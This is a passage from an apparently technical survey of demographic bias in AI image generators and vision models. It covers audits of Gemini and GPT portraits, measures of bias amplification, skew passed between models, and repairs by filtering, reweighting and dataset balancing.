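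DeepFace labelled 95.9% of the people in Gemini's images and 96.9% of those in GPT's as White. It labelled 93.7% of the people in Gemini's images as women and 70.6% of those in GPT's as men. Both models mostly showed young adults, with an average estimated age of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT. The table gives the share of men for each prompt and the average skin tone on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

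| Prompt | GPT, men | Gemini, men | GPT, skin tone | Gemini, skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% | 3.52 | 5.14 |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% | 3.85 | 4.46 |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% | 3.42 | 4.49 |

The share of men in GPT's images was 99.2% for "a human being" and 27.5% for "someone", a difference far too large to be due to chance. GPT's overall figure of 70.6% is therefore an average over an arbitrary choice of words. Without "someone" it would be 85%, and an auditor who had tried only "someone" would have reported that GPT defaults to women.

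Balestri suggests that Gemini may generate many women because it was over-corrected for male-dominated training data, and that the men GPT generates may reflect the data more closely. The audit can't test either explanation because Balestri could not inspect either company's training data or tuning.

None of the 1,600 people Gemini generated was labelled Black. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)¹⁶⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.19%. If the labels are correct, the result rules out a rate much above one in 500, averaged over the four prompts. For any single prompt, with 400 pictures, the limit is about 0.75%. GPT produced 38 people labelled Black, or 2.4%, with a 95% range of about 1.7% to 3.2%.

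### How far to trust the labels

Balestri reports no human check of the race labels, and DeepFace makes many mistakes on race. If it recognised only half of the Black people in Gemini's pictures, the upper limit on their share would double to about 0.37%. Even if it recognised only one in ten, the limit would be 1.9%, so Black people would still be very rare in the pictures.

The White majority is also robust to labelling errors. If DeepFace labelled every White face correctly but also called half of all other faces White, Gemini's true White share would still be (95.9 − 50) / (100 − 50), or about 92%. DeepFace labelled 59% of the faces in Gupta and Brown's Stable Diffusion pictures White, so it doesn't give that label to almost every generated face.

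The labels are much weaker evidence about the small groups. DeepFace labelled 42 of the people in Gemini's images Latino and 23 Middle Eastern, and labellers often confuse both groups with White people. Correcting a few dozen mistakes among the 1,535 people labelled White could double either count.

With a skin-tone scale, auditors don't have to decide who looks Latino, but skin tone is not the same as race. For the prompt "a person", about 71% of Gemini's people had skin of Fitzpatrick type III or darker, although DeepFace labelled nearly all of Gemini's people White. Between 89% and 94% of GPT's people had one of the two lightest types, depending on the prompt. Race labels alone would have missed this difference between the models. An audit of who appears still needs them, though, because many East Asian people have skin as light as many White people's, so skin tone alone wouldn't reveal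 that a generator never showed East Asian people.

Skin tone in a generated picture also depends on the lighting, which the model generates along with the face. Balestri evened out the contrast and then corrected the colours by treating the brightest part of the background as white. The program averaged the most common skin colours, excluding the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. The colour correction helps when the whole picture has an orange tint, but if the brightest part of the background is a beige wall, it will make the face look cooler than it should.

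Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, cameras and backgrounds shifted apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. Lighting could therefore account for the 0.66-step gap between the two models for the prompt "a human being", but the 1.62-step gap for "a person" is harder to explain that way.

Balestri noticed that the women often had blush or warm-toned make-up on their cheeks, which the program counted as skin, and suggests that this may partly explain why women's skin measured darker than men's. Since Gemini mostly produced women, make-up could also have widened the gap between the models. But women were 72.5% of GPT's people for "someone" and 0.8% for "a human being", yet the average skin tone for "someone" was slightly lighter. These results suggest that make-up doesn't fully explain the gap between the models, unless the women in Gemini's images wore much more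 of it. An auditor could check by comparing skin on the forehead or neck, where blush is less common.

### Audits of later models

*EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven generators, including GPT Image 1.5 and the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, on scenes such as an apartment fire or a fall on a subway platform. When the prompt named no group, 86% of the people in danger and 69% of the nearest bystanders were men. Older people made up 8% of the people in danger. The gender split was on average 27 points from even in the emergencies and 15 points from even in matched everyday scenes, so a test with only calm portraits can understate a generator's skew.

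Medium skin tones were the most common in these scenes, accounting for 68% of the people in danger and 50% of the bystanders. Dark skin tones made up less than 7% of each group. These results are compatible with Balestri's figure of 96% White, because Tang and colleagues count steps 4 to 6 of a ten-point scale as medium, and Gemini's averages in the February audit were between 4 and 5.2 on the Monk scale. Smoke and darkness may also have made skin look darker in the emergencies. Tang and colleagues had people check labels on 400 pictures, but they report agreement rates for the bystanders' actions, not for skin tone.

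Gemini 3.1 had the most even gender mix of the seven, about 9 points from an even split on average, compared with 28 for GPT Image 1.5. Gemini 2.5 was 44 points from an even split in February. Google may have changed the default, or pictures of emergencies may include more men. Running Balestri's four prompts on the newer version would help separate these explanations.

Dai and colleagues tested GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image), Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3. When they asked for a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony, all four models produced a White couple. For each of 1,831 scenes, the researchers wrote one prompt that left an attribute open, one that asked for the stereotype and one that asked for its opposite. When the prompt left the attribute open, Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52% of pictures and the opposite in 5%.

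Those rates don't describe ordinary use, because Dai and colleagues selected the scenes from 4,705 candidates by keeping those in which Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype. It leaned that way in about a third of the candidates. Comparing how the model handles opposite requests is more informative. In the scenes with the strongest default, it followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. Asked for a woman working as a mover, it drew a man every time. Naming the missing group therefore doesn't always override the default.

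A generator's default also includes how people look within a group. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, audited 27 generators with prompts that never mentioned attractiveness. American adults rated the attractiveness of faces from 23 of them on a seven-point scale, and every generator's faces scored higher than real photographs, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. Galton's composites were also better looking than the men in them, but Alvero and colleagues didn't test whether averaging made the generated faces more attractive. They mention training on users' preferences and filtering of the data as other possible causes.

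Their results also show why auditors have to repeat the human check for each new model. On average, three automatic measures of attractiveness rated faces from three recent commercial systems, including Nano Banana 2, no higher than the photographs, but people rated those systems' faces well above the photographs. From GPT Image 1.5 to GPT Image 2, the average excess over the photographs on the three automatic measures fell from 1.15 standard deviations to 0.65, while people's ratings changed little. A labeller trained on photographs may miss features that people notice in newer generated faces.

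The advantage varied by race. When the prompts named a race, White faces scored higher than Black ones, by 0.61 standard deviations on the main automatic measure, compared with 0.23 in real photographs. The measure may favour White faces, but a constant preference would not explain why the gap was larger in generated images. In a separate experiment, people who had seen eight very attractive generated faces recommended 72.5% of real job candidates for an interview, while people who had seen ordinary photographs recommended 77.4%. The researchers chose those eight faces for their high ratings, so typical generated faces may have less effect.

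### GLEaN and the default as a single portrait

Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) designed *GLEaN* to show a generator's default to people who don't read statistical tables. They ran 40 prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a felon", on Stable Diffusion XL and blended more than 1,000 pictures per prompt, according to the supplement. A program finds 468 points on each face and discards faces turned or tilted too far. It then rotates and scales the rest so that the eyes line up, much as Galton did with pins. The blended portrait uses the median value of each pixel, which gives a sharper picture than the mean.

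An automatic labeller classified only six of the 40 portraits as women. The portrait for "convict" had a skin tone of 9 on the Monk scale, compared with 5 for "doctor" and "software engineer". In a study with 291 Americans, people who saw the portraits recognised the biases about as well as people who saw a table of numbers, but they spent 56 seconds looking, compared with 83 seconds for the table.

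As in the example with glasses, the median removes even the faint trace of a minority that a mean keeps. If a pixel is light in 51 of 100 pictures and dark in the other 49, the median is as light as if all 100 were light. Real skin tones vary within each group, so the median would shift somewhat as the minority grew, but a median portrait can still look like a man whether men are 60% or 99% of the pictures. The six female median portraits out of 40 therefore don't mean that 15% of the people pictured were women.

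The face filter could also skew the portrait if the generator more often draws one group in profile or with distorted faces. Clothes and surroundings largely disappear from the portrait. Ding and colleagues also warn that a portrait of "a felon" without an explanation could spread the stereotype it was meant to expose, which is roughly what happened with Galton's composites of criminals. An auditor who publishes such a portrait should show each group's share and a random selection of the original pictures next to it.

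### Homes, streets and national dress

A prompt for "a living room" names no country, but the image still has to show furniture and a window view from some part of the world. The most thorough recent study of this is *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, for which Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) wrote 280 everyday prompts about subjects such as housing, transport, religion and fashion. They submitted each prompt in English with no country named, then repeated it for 31 combinations of country and language, naming the country and using one of its languages.

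Urman and colleagues tested DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. In all three, a language model rewrites the prompt and adds detail before the image model receives it. Users usually can't turn this off, and the companies' websites don't show them the rewritten prompt. Urman and colleagues retrieved the rewritten prompts through the APIs and measured the distance between the versions with and without a country as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

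The United States was closest to the default in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, was furthest, at up to 0.47. The American and British prompts were in English, like the prompts that named no country, which could have brought their results closer to the default. But language can't be the whole reason, because Germany came third with German prompts, ahead of Australia and India with English ones.

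The measure compares texts, so it is indirect evidence about pictures. It correlated positively with a similar measure on the pictures themselves, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.50. The result ranks only the countries in the study, few of which were in Africa, South-East Asia or Latin America. It supports the claim that the default is closer to the United States than to the other places tested, but a picture generated from a prompt that names no country could still not resemble any particular place.

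When a prompt did name a country, the rewriting often added the same few details whatever the subject. Finland got snow and birch trees even in prompts about politics or advertising, and Switzerland got chalets and fondue. Saudi Arabia got deserts and the thobe, a long robe, while Mexico got sombreros and mariachi bands. For the Swiss and Nordic prompts, 77% to 96% of the rewritten versions contained at least one of the ten most distinctive words. These details mark other countries as departures from a default, while a living room in the United States remains ordinary.

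To find out whether the rewriting caused the stereotypes, Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India to two image models that don't rewrite prompts. Kangaroos and the outback appeared as distinctive features of Australia, and cobblestones and pubs as distinctive features of Britain, only with the rewritten prompts. For India, the image models added bindis and dhotis, a traditional garment for men, even with the original prompts. An auditor should therefore save the rewritten prompt with each picture, because retraining the image model won't remove a stereotype that is already in the prompt.

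In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied objects in more detail, using 160,000 pictures of ten things, such as houses, cars and chairs, in 16 countries. Every prompt named a country, so the study doesn't test what the models show by default. Across four open models, 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria showed a dirt or gravel road, while 85% of those in the United States showed a paved one. In one model's pictures of Egyptian houses, 99% of the houses were made of stone. Without figures for real Nigerian roads and Egyptian houses, we can't tell how far these shares are from reality.

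Comparing generated images with real photographs gives firmer evidence of missing variety. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every listed form is equally common, objects in a worldwide collection of photographs scored 0.60 and generated objects scored 0.44. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) reports that generated pictures for a named country were moderately realistic but covered almost none of the range of real pictures from that country. The same can happen with the United States, the country closest to the default. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) notes that a generated American street scene can look entirely plausible and still represent only a narrow part of the country.

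Some defaults don't vary by country. Basu and colleagues found that the models consistently failed to produce chairs without backrests, whichever country the prompt named. An audit that only compared countries would have missed this default because it would have found no difference between them.

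## Deciding whether a model copied the skew or enlarged it

If a generator rarely shows women as engineers, its developer needs to know whether the model copied the shortage from its training pictures or made it worse. A copied skew has to be fixed in the data, but if the model enlarged the skew, which is called bias amplification, different training or sampling settings may help. Counting the women in the generated pictures isn't enough to tell which happened, because the answer depends on what the count is compared with.

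### Three baselines for the same pictures

Suppose a generator shows women in 30% of its pictures of architects, ten points below their 40% share of the country's architects. Women make up 35% of the people in training pictures with "architect" in the caption, but only 25% in the subset whose captions, like the auditor's prompt, don't mention gender. The model enlarged the skew by five points compared with all the training pictures of architects, but reduced it by five points compared with that subset.

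Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found a similar reversal with a text model that filled in pronouns in sentences about occupations. They scored the same answers against several baselines. A positive score meant that the model's answers linked occupation and gender more strongly than the baseline did. The score was 0.137 against equal use of "he" and "she", 0.037 against Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training text, and −0.125 against US labour statistics.

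Roos and colleagues point out that comparing a model's output with real-world statistics, as Bianchi and colleagues did for Stable Diffusion in 2023, can't show whether the model or its training data is responsible for the skew.

### The first measure of amplification

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the measure that later studies adapted. The researchers trained a model on imSitu, a collection of photographs each labelled with an activity and the people and things involved in it. The model predicted these labels together, so it could use the activity as a clue to the person's gender, and gender as a clue to the activity. The analysis covered 212 activities.

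For an activity *o* and a gender *g*, the bias score is:

b(*o*, *g*) = pictures of *o* with gender *g* / pictures of *o* with either gender

They calculated this score from the training labels, written b\*, and from the model's labels for new pictures, written b̃. The amplification is the average change:

mean amplification = (1 / |O|) × Σ [b̃(*o*, *g*) − b\*(*o*, *g*)]

|O| is the number of activities. The sum includes only pairs in which b\* is above 1 / |G|, where |G| is the number of groups. With two genders, this means the one with more than half of the training pictures.

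Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training set but only 16% in the model's predictions. Women's share rose from 67% to 84%, which adds 0.17 to the sum. The average amplification was 0.050, or five percentage points, across all activities and 0.072 across those in which one gender had more than 70% of the training pictures. Amplification occurred for only 46% of the activities.

A model could produce a change of this size by guessing the majority whenever a picture is unclear, which is the most-likely rule from the example with glasses. If it recognised the gender of half the people cooking and answered "woman" for the rest, men's share would fall from 33% to 16.5%.

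### Base rates and direction

The 2017 measure ignores how common each group is in the whole dataset. Zhao and colleagues also tested COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which about 71% of the people are men. Men appear in 56% of its pictures with ovens, so the measure classifies ovens as male-associated. But women appear in the oven pictures more often than their share of the dataset would predict. When the model reduced men's share of those pictures by ten points, it strengthened the link between ovens and women, yet the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

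Wang and Russakovsky's measure corrects this by first checking whether a group *a* and a label *t*, such as an activity or object, occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated, the same comparison as in Ducher's Z. If they do, *y* is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The measure is:

BiasAmp = (1 / (|A| × |T|)) × Σ [*y* × Δ + (1 − *y*) × (−Δ)]

|A| and |T| are the numbers of groups and labels, and the sum covers every pair. Δ is the change in how often the two go together, and there are two versions of it:

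- *Group to label*: Δ = P(model predicts *t*, given group *a*) − P(*t* is correct, given group *a*)
- *Label to group*: Δ = P(model predicts *a*, given label *t*) − P(*a* is correct, given label *t*)

Suppose a dataset has 90 men, 30 of them cooking, and 30 women, 20 of them cooking. A model identifies everyone's gender correctly but labels all the women and none of the men as cooking. Men are 60% of the real cooks, so the 2017 measure tracks men's share of the cooks, which falls to zero in the model's predictions, and gives a score of −0.6. The new measure takes into account that women cook more often than men in this dataset. The model raised the cooking rate from two thirds to one for women and lowered it from one third to zero for men. Both changes strengthen the existing link between gender and cooking, so the group-to-label score is +0.33.

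Keeping the directions separate also helps a developer find the faulty part of a model. In COCO, men are 70% of the people pictured with keyboards, but 83% in the model's predictions. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model detected too few keyboards in pictures of men, but labelled too many people with keyboards as men. The developer should therefore correct the model's gender labelling, or stop predicting gender if the product doesn't need it.

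In another experiment, the people in the pictures were covered. The 2017 score rose from 0.010 to 0.019, as if hiding people's gender had made the model more biased. The directional scores show that the effect of gender on the object labels disappeared. The 2017 score rose because the effect of objects on the gender labels grew from 0.027 to 0.049, as the model had few other clues to gender.

Much of the original COCO result came from a general tendency to label people as men. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true share was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold so that the shares matched, the 2017 score fell from 0.040 to 0.001. They also found that scores vary enough between training runs with different random starting points to hide any difference between three network designs. A developer who compares two models should therefore train each several times.

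*DPA* (2024) keeps the two directions but estimates each link by training a separate program to predict one label from the other. All these measures treat the correct labels as the ideal, so a perfectly accurate classifier shows no amplification, however skewed its dataset is. A prompt like "a photo of an engineer" doesn't specify a gender, so an image generator has no correct label to match, and auditors can only compare group shares.

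### Short prompts and detailed captions

In a well-known example, women made up 25% of the people in training pictures of engineers but only 10% of those that Stable Diffusion generated. Smith and colleagues cite these figures in their 2026 survey as an example of amplification. The figures come from *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, in which Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) use them to make nearly the opposite point. Women were also about 10% of the engineers in the training pictures whose captions didn't indicate gender. The prompts didn't indicate gender either, so the model had matched the most comparable part of its data.

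The difference arises because captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected, as with race in the example of White and Black doctors. Seshadri and colleagues found gender words in the captions of 68% of female mechanics but 30% of male ones, so leaving out captions that contain such words removes a larger share of the women.

To measure the effect, Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations and four prompts. They adapted the 2017 measure to percentages of women:

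amplification = |% women generated − 50| − |% women in training − 50|

For engineers, the difference is 15 points (40 − 25) using all the training pictures as the baseline, and zero using only those without gender words. The table gives the averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4 across all occupations.

| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | Short test prompts | 12.57 points |
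| Without gender words | Short test prompts | 8.66 |
| Most similar to the prompt | Short test prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar, without gender words | Short test prompts | 4.35 |
| All that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
| Without gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

Choosing similar captions helps because they also match the prompt in other ways. Many training captions with the word "president" refer to heads of companies or clubs, but the generator mostly produced images of heads of state. The two corrections together removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification.

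The 0.68 points in the fifth row are weak evidence that the model only copied the skew. Many of those captions named a gender, and the model followed them 98% of the time, so its share of women could hardly differ from the share in the data. The last row is a better test, although captions can still hint at gender with words like "bearded".

The remaining 4.35 points are harder to interpret. They varied by prompt, from 1.1 for "a photo of the face of" to 8.7 for "a portrait photo of", and for two of the four prompts the result could have been due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues also excluded occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training data and the other in the generated pictures, so the average leaves out these reversals. Some real amplification probably remains. Guidance and other sampling settings could cause it, so an auditor who reports amplification should also report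 those settings.

The correction does not change the result for someone who types "engineer" and gets one woman in ten pictures. But it matters to the developer, who might otherwise look for a fault in the model when the captions are a large part of the problem.

### The transfer test on LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues used their labels for LAION-400M to test how well the data predicts a model's gender bias across thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the pictures whose captions contained it and kept those that showed only women or only men. The data score was the share showing women. They dropped words that appeared fewer than 100 times, which left 2,261 from the larger of their two word lists.

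They scored CLIP by comparing the embedding of each word with those of pictures of women and men:

CLIP score = (average cosine with women − average cosine with men) / standard deviation of all the cosines

The prompt for Stable Diffusion was "A picture of a" followed by the word, and the target was 100 pictures that each showed one person whose gender was clear. The score was the share of women in those pictures.

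They then fitted a straight line to the data scores and model scores. For the CLIP model they show in detail, R², the share of the variation in model scores that the line accounts for, was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which pictures of women and men they used. It was highest with pictures from LAION-400M. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, R² was 0.64 and 0.63. These versions were trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B, so the test assumes that the two collections link words and genders in similar ways.

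Girrbach and colleagues conclude that the data can explain 60–70% of the models' gender bias. This figure is an R², the share of the differences between words that the data explains. A model can have a high R² and still enlarge the skew in its data. Suppose women make up 40%, 50% and 60% of the training pictures for three occupations. If women make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the pictures the model generates, it has doubled every deviation from an even split, yet R² is 1. R² is also 1 if the generated shares are 20%, 30% and 40%, a shift of 20 percentage points towards men in every occupation.

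To detect amplification, an auditor also needs the slope and position of the line. For Stable Diffusion, both scores are shares of women, so a slope above 1 would mean the model exaggerates the differences between words. This doesn't work for CLIP, because its scores are in different units from the data.

The unexplained 30–40% doesn't measure amplification either. Some of it is chance, since a share based on 100 pictures has a standard error of up to five percentage points, and labelling errors add more. Girrbach and colleagues also mention nonlinear relationships and indirect effects, in which other words in the captions influence the model. Guidance could produce a nonlinear relationship. In its idealised form, with a weight of 1 and an even gender split in the whole dataset, it turns a share of 60% into 69% but 80% into 94%.

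A correlation also can't prove that the data caused the bias. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a text encoder from CLIP, which may have learned the same stereotypes from its own training data, which isn't public. Proof would require training the same model on datasets that differ only in their mix of people. Maluleke and colleagues did this on a small scale with StyleGAN2-ADA, and the racial mix of the generated faces followed that of the training set each time. Their result makes a causal link likely for gender in larger models too, but doesn't establish how strong that link is.

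For race, the results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White. Only about 7% of the people labelled in LAION-400M were Black. At that rate, 100 pictures for a word would include about seven Black people, but chance could easily make it three or eleven. Data scores this noisy would hide even a strong link between the data and the model, so the result doesn't show that racial bias comes from somewhere other than the data.

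### When shares change with a prompt's tone

In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a shortage of minorities in the training data can't be the only cause of bias. If it were, a generator should show too few people from a minority whether the prompt is flattering or not. They tested eight open models with pairs of prompts such as "rich" and "poor", and compared each group's share of the generated images with its share of a reference population.

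Their manifestation factor starts at 0.5. If a group's share is too low for both prompts or too high for both, the factor falls, which they call "ignorance". If the share is too low for one and too high for the other, the factor rises, which they call "discrimination". The size of each change is the sum of the two squared deviations, multiplied by a weight.

Suppose a group is 20% of the reference population, and a model shows it in 5% of the pictures of rich people and 35% of the pictures of poor people. Both shares differ from the reference by 0.15, so with a weight of 1, the factor rises by 0.15² + 0.15², or 0.045. The eight models had final factors between 0.625 and 0.657.

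This is good evidence against scarcity as the only cause, but the factor also depends on the reference population. If the group in the example made up 40% of that population, both shares would be too low, and the same pictures would count as ignorance. Luo and colleagues used world population figures and, for occupations, US labour statistics, which can't show whether the models enlarged the skew in their training data.

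Associations in the training data could produce the same pattern without any amplification. If 5% of the people in pictures captioned "rich" and 35% of those in pictures captioned "poor" belonged to the group, a model that copied its data exactly would get the same score. LAION-400M has such associations, including an excess of Middle Eastern people in pictures with crime-related captions. Luo and colleagues attribute the pattern to stereotypes in the training data. They therefore argue against representational bias as the only cause, but stereotypical bias in the data remains a likely one. A test for amplification would compare how much each group's share changes between "rich" and "poor" in the training pictures with how much it changes in the generated ones.

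The same study also tested three faster models made from Stable Diffusion XL by distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. Their default output scored between 85.8 and 87.8 for how closely it matched the reference population, compared with 89.3 for the original. The differences are small, but they suggest that a later stage of development can add skew beyond what comes from the original data.

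### LeCun and Gebru on the source of bias

The dispute between Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru began after PULSE produced a White version of Barack Obama. The Gradient quotes LeCun as saying that machine-learning systems are biased when their data is biased. He added that if exactly the same system were trained on a dataset from Senegal, "everyone will look African". According to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, Gebru replied that blaming the data alone played down bias within the machine-learning community. In a tutorial quoted by VentureBeat, she said that fairness is about society as well as datasets and mathematics.

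According to VentureBeat, LeCun later wrote that the claim had been about PULSE and that data was not the only source of bias in general. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) describes how he then left Twitter.

Jalal and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs came close to testing LeCun's prediction about Senegal. PULSE favoured whichever animal was in the majority in training, but it returned far fewer of the minority than posterior sampling did. Its faces were still uneven when the training data was balanced. LeCun was right that the data determined which group PULSE favoured, but wrong to treat it as the whole explanation, because PULSE's search greatly enlarged the skew.

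*Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that PULSE was 79% to 90% accurate on race after its developers trained it on a more diverse dataset. But these figures match the rates at which Menon and colleagues' search found a matching face of any race, so they may not measure accuracy on race and may not support LeCun.

Gebru's argument was broader, and experiments on trained models can test only part of it. People decide which photographs to collect, how to caption them and which groups to include in a test. The mostly White test set for PULSE, for example, did not affect what the model learned, but it made the problem harder to notice before release. *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, a letter prompted by the dispute, considers a lending system that causes harm even though its data is unbiased.

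For gender in Stable Diffusion, later evidence is closer to LeCun's position. Much of the apparent amplification disappeared when Seshadri and colleagues compared similar captions, and the data predicted most of the differences between words in the LAION-400M test. But much of the skew in that data comes from people's habit of naming only what they find unusual, which is the kind of social cause Gebru had in mind.

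### Skew passed between models

A generated picture often becomes the input to another model, so a skew can also appear when one model passes information to the next. Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, using two datasets of real photographs, PHASE and RAF-DB. The vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT described the activity or emotion in each photograph in 50 to 60 words, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated a new picture from the description.

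The descriptions seldom mentioned gender, age or ethnicity, and most used words like "person" or "they". So the generator had to fill in those details again, as it does with any neutral prompt.

| Photographs | Group | Original | Regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy faces, RAF-DB | Women | 59.1% | 92.0% |
| Happy faces, RAF-DB | Asian people | 16.4% | 0.7% |
| Happy faces, RAF-DB | Black people | 8.2% | 19.7% |
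| Happy faces, RAF-DB | People aged 40 or over | 25.0% | 7.9% |
| Dance and music, PHASE | Women | 22.8% | 66.2% |

The paper also gives the 59.1% and 92.0% figures for happy people in PHASE, but the counts in its results imply a rise from about 50% to 77%.

Some of these changes enlarged an existing skew, while others reversed one. By Seshadri and colleagues' formula, regenerating the happy faces amplified the skew by about 33 points. In the dance and music pictures, the share of women almost tripled, from 23% to 66%, but by the same formula the skew fell by 11 points, because 66% is closer to an even split. The share of women also rose in sports pictures, against the usual stereotype. In these cases, the generator seems to have replaced the original mix with its own default, so a measure that only tracks distance from an even split can miss a large change.

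The labels for the original photographs came with the datasets, while LLaVA-NeXT labelled the regenerated ones, so some of the change could come from switching labellers. That is unlikely to explain the near disappearance of Asian people, because LLaVA-NeXT would have had to mislabel about 96% of them.

Dogan and colleagues suggest that the describing model may also rely on irrelevant features such as hair. Their evidence is weak, because in PHASE the model attended almost equally to hair, face, body and background.

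The main experiments passed each photograph through the two models only once, so they don't show that skew keeps growing with every round. In smaller tests with more rounds, successive pictures and descriptions soon became very similar, which suggests that most of the change happens early. Saving the descriptions makes it possible to tell which model lost a visible characteristic. If the description leaves it out, the describing model lost it, and if the description includes it but the new picture doesn't show it, the generator did.

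## Repairing the skew and checking the repair

A developer can correct a skew by changing the training data, the training process, the way the model generates a picture, or the prompt. Repairs to the data address the cause most directly, but they usually require retraining the model. Changing the prompt takes much less work and is possible even with another company's model. Smith and colleagues call this a superficial patch, because the old default can return whenever someone uses the model without the changed prompt.

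### Collecting more pictures

Collecting more pictures from the same source barely changes each group's share, so the new pictures have to come from a different source. If 50 of a dataset's 1,000 pictures show a certain group, a developer who discards nothing has to add 188 pictures of that group to raise its share to 20%, or 900 to raise it to 50%. If each of the 900 showed a different person, they would cost about $140,000 at the price per person that Sony paid for FHIBE.

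The new pictures also have to differ from one another. If they all come from one studio, a network can learn to rely on the studio's backdrop. Accuracy will then rise on pictures from that studio but not on pictures of the group from elsewhere, a sign that the repair has failed.

### Filtering

Removing unwanted pictures can create a new skew. Before training the image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI filtered violent and sexual pictures out of a collection of hundreds of millions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a test of the filters on an earlier generator, GLIDE. For the prompt "a ceo", a version trained on the unfiltered data showed more men than women, while one trained on the filtered data showed almost only men.

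The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filters may have been biased. The filters were also deliberately strict. They removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly pictures that didn't break the company's rules.

If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to 48% of their combined uses (86 / 180). That change seems too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. The loss was probably larger for some kinds of pictures than for others, so a developer should also count pairs of words, such as "woman" and "CEO", before and after filtering.

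OpenAI corrected the effect with weights. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. That leaves two cats for every dog, and counting each dog's error twice during training restores the balance. To find the weights for real pictures, OpenAI trained a small classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset:

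weight = P(unfiltered) / P(filtered)

A picture that the classifier gives an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier simple, because a powerful one could have learned the filters' exact rule instead of the broad kinds of picture the filters had made rarer.

The weights brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" back to within about 1% of their original values, but that only undoes the damage from the filters. A generator trained on the unfiltered data already showed more men than women as chief executives, and these weights can't correct that.

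For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad training-data filters and added narrower ones for graphic material. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

### What balancing did for CLIP

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models to test what balancing a dataset can fix. They used WebLI, a large collection of captioned web images, and tried to correct both the unequal numbers of men and women (representational bias) and the links between gender and occupations (stereotypical bias).

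The balancing algorithm gives each picture a probability of staying in the dataset. It sets these probabilities so that men and women reach their target shares and each occupation is equally common among both, while discarding as little as possible. For example, if 80 of 100 pictures of pilots show men, keeping all the women and a quarter of the men leaves 20 of each. Balancing WebLI removed about 10% of its data.

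To test for representational bias, the researchers had each model choose between "man" and "woman" for 8,000 pictures from ImageNet, few of which show people. A model without this bias should favour neither word on average. Balancing the training data brought the models closer to that, while more training on the original data did little. Using the balanced data for the last 10% of training was enough. But when a model trained on balanced data switched back to the original data for the last 10%, much of the benefit disappeared.

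Fine-tuning, which means briefly training a finished model further, can therefore repair representational bias with little compute. It is less effective against stereotypical bias. The links between gender and occupations weakened only gradually as a model trained longer on balanced data, and it made no difference whether that training came first or last.

Even full training on balanced data left most of the stereotypical bias in place. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, on 10 billion examples with and without balancing. They then paired random pictures of a man and a woman and had each model choose which one showed, say, a nurse. For the occupation with the largest gap, the model trained without balancing chose one gender 69% of the time on FairFace pictures, compared with 65% for the model trained with balancing. On three sets of test pictures, balancing shrank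 the largest gap by 12% to 28%.

Other objects in the images can preserve the link between gender and occupation. If machines appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data, a model may associate a cockpit with men even when half the pilots are women. The researchers also tried removing the links between gender and objects such as computers and briefcases. This further reduced representational bias but made the algorithm less effective at repairing stereotypical bias, probably because it couldn't meet all the requirements at once.

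Balancing made CLIP better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions. The algorithm had mostly removed pictures of people, who appear in over 40% of the caption-test pictures but few of the object-test pictures. With SigLIP and better-filtered data, balancing slightly improved both results. Developers should therefore test a balanced model on pictures of people as well as objects.

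### Synthetic pictures

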